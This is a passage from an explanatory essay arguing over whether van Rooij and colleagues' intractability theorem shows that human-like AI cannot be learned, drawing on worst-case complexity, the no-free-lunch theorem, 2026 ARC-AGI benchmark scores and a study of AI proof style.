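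The low bar makes such a repair even harder. A program passes if it is slightly better than chance on average over all situations, even if it only guesses on the hard ones. Suppose there are two possible behaviours, 1% of situations are easy to predict, and the rest are as unpredictable as the output of a good cipher. A program that predicts the easy situations correctly and guesses in the others is right 50.5% of the time. This is a non-negligible advantage as long as the easy share does not shrink towards zero as situations get longer. A proof about human data would therefore have to show that practically everything people do is unpredictable to an efficient learner. Van Rooij and colleagues set the bar low to make their theorem stronger, but this also makes it much less plausible that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

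Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable, a point that does not depend on the theorem. He does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour.

Van Rooij and Guest repeated the stronger conclusion in a 2026 article for psychologists. Radboud University's account, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, quotes van Rooij as saying that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition", even with astronomical resources. This goes further than the original forecast, which was about the next few decades. The account cites the earlier research for this claim and gives no new argument that human behaviour is among the hard distributions. Van Rooij and Guest also warn against using AI models as substitutes for people in experiments, partly because predicting behaviour does not explain it, just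 as tide tables predicted the tides long before anyone understood them. This warning is reasonable whether or not the theorem applies to human data.

### Worst cases and uniform averages

The Ingenia Theorem is a worst-case result, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem is about averages. Under a uniform prior, even a learner with unlimited computing power can only guess. In Perfect-vs-Chance, however, the examples can contain all the information a learner needs. If a perfect program of at most 1,000 bits exists, then with 70,000 random examples there is a 99% chance that every program within that length that fits them all has an error rate below 1%. A learner with unlimited time could find one by trying all the programs. But there are about 2^1,001 of them, and under the usual assumptions about NP-hard problems, the theorem implies that no shortcut works in every case.

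The two kinds of result also differ in how many targets they cover. Most functions in the uniform average are patternless. A worst-case result implies that every efficient method fails on at least one distribution, but not that such distributions are common. Guerzhoy compares this to SAT, a logic puzzle in which one chooses yes/no values to satisfy a list of conditions. SAT is NP-hard in general, but there is a fast method for puzzles in which each condition involves at most two values, so the general result doesn't show that a given puzzle is hard. Goldfeder and colleagues draw the same distinction for planning problems, which are intractable in the worst case but often manageable in practice.

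An argument based on a worst-case result needs a different reply from one that assumes a uniform prior. Compression experiments contradict the claim that real datasets are uniform draws, but they don't show that training can find a good model efficiently. The targets in the hard cases of Perfect-vs-Chance, like ciphers, can have short descriptions and still be impractical to learn. Evidence against the intractability claim has to come from what training achieves on human tasks.

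### What the latest models can do

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes tests of how well AI systems handle unfamiliar tasks. In ARC-AGI-3, players must work out the rules and goals of game-like environments without instructions. When the test appeared, the foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

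Scores on the previous version of the test rose similarly. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 model. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 95.8%.

These results bear most directly on Chollet's 2017 remark that the AI systems of the time were "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks". That fairly described programs that only played Go or sorted images, but it does not fit general-purpose models that can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, because people designed the environments for other people to solve, and the environments are full of regularities. The results show how far a system can generalise without succeeding on all possible problems, but they do not show that an intelligence explosion will follow.

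LeCun's count is also unaffected, because a model that scores 100% still computes a negligible share of all functions, as did the models that scored under 1%. The results support Majumdar's point about definitions, since the same model scored 70.3% or 100% depending on the setup. Anyone making a claim about its generality has to specify the test conditions as well as the tasks.

ARC-AGI-3 scores show that general-purpose models can adapt to new tasks, which is the ability Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure. But testing their preference for specialists would require comparing a general-purpose model with specialists that had the same budget. ARC-AGI-3 does not do this, so it cannot show which design uses resources better.

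No benchmark result can refute van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, which is about how difficulty grows over all distributions. But evidence can test their claim that existing systems fail even the theorem's low standard, because that claim is about particular systems and human data. Language models continue ordinary human text with acceptable words far more often than chance, which is strong evidence against the claim for situations of the length people have tested. The ARC-AGI-3 scores also count against the broader forecast that machine learning will not come close to human-level problem-solving in the near future, at least for this kind of task. They do not measure whether the models behave like people while solving it.

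AI can be capable at mathematics without being human-like. Large language models achieved a series of breakthroughs in mathematical proof in 2026. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI-generated proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* with the human originals by looking at which earlier results each proof cites. The citations in different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to those in the human proofs. This pattern held across models, and the AI and human proofs were more likely to diverge on propositions with more complex proofs.

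Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that careful tests would reveal such differences. But intractability is not needed to explain them, because a model can learn to produce correct proofs without any incentive to write them as a human would. A correct proof that cites unusual propositions may also be one that some mathematician could have written, which would make it human-like under their formal definition. A difference in style is therefore not enough to show that human-likeness cannot scale, as they claim. A better test would measure whether models fall towards chance as situations become more complex, across a wide range of human situations.
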